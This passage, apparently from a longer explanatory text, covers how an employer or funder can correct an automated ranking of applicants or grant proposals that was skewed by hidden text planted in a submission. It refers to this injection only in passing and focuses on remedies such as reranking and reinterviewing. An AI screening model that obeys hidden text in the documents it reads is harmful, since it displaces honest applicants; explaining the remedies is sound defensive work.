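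Only the employer can easily correct the result, because it has everyone's scores and can invite another candidate. It should rerun the ranking without the hidden text and interview anyone who would have made the shortlist. If it has finished the interviews but not made an offer, it can add another. A funder can also rerank its proposals before it announces the awards. Once someone has started the job or spent the grant, the employer or funder can do little more than tell the displaced applicant what happened and invite them to apply again.
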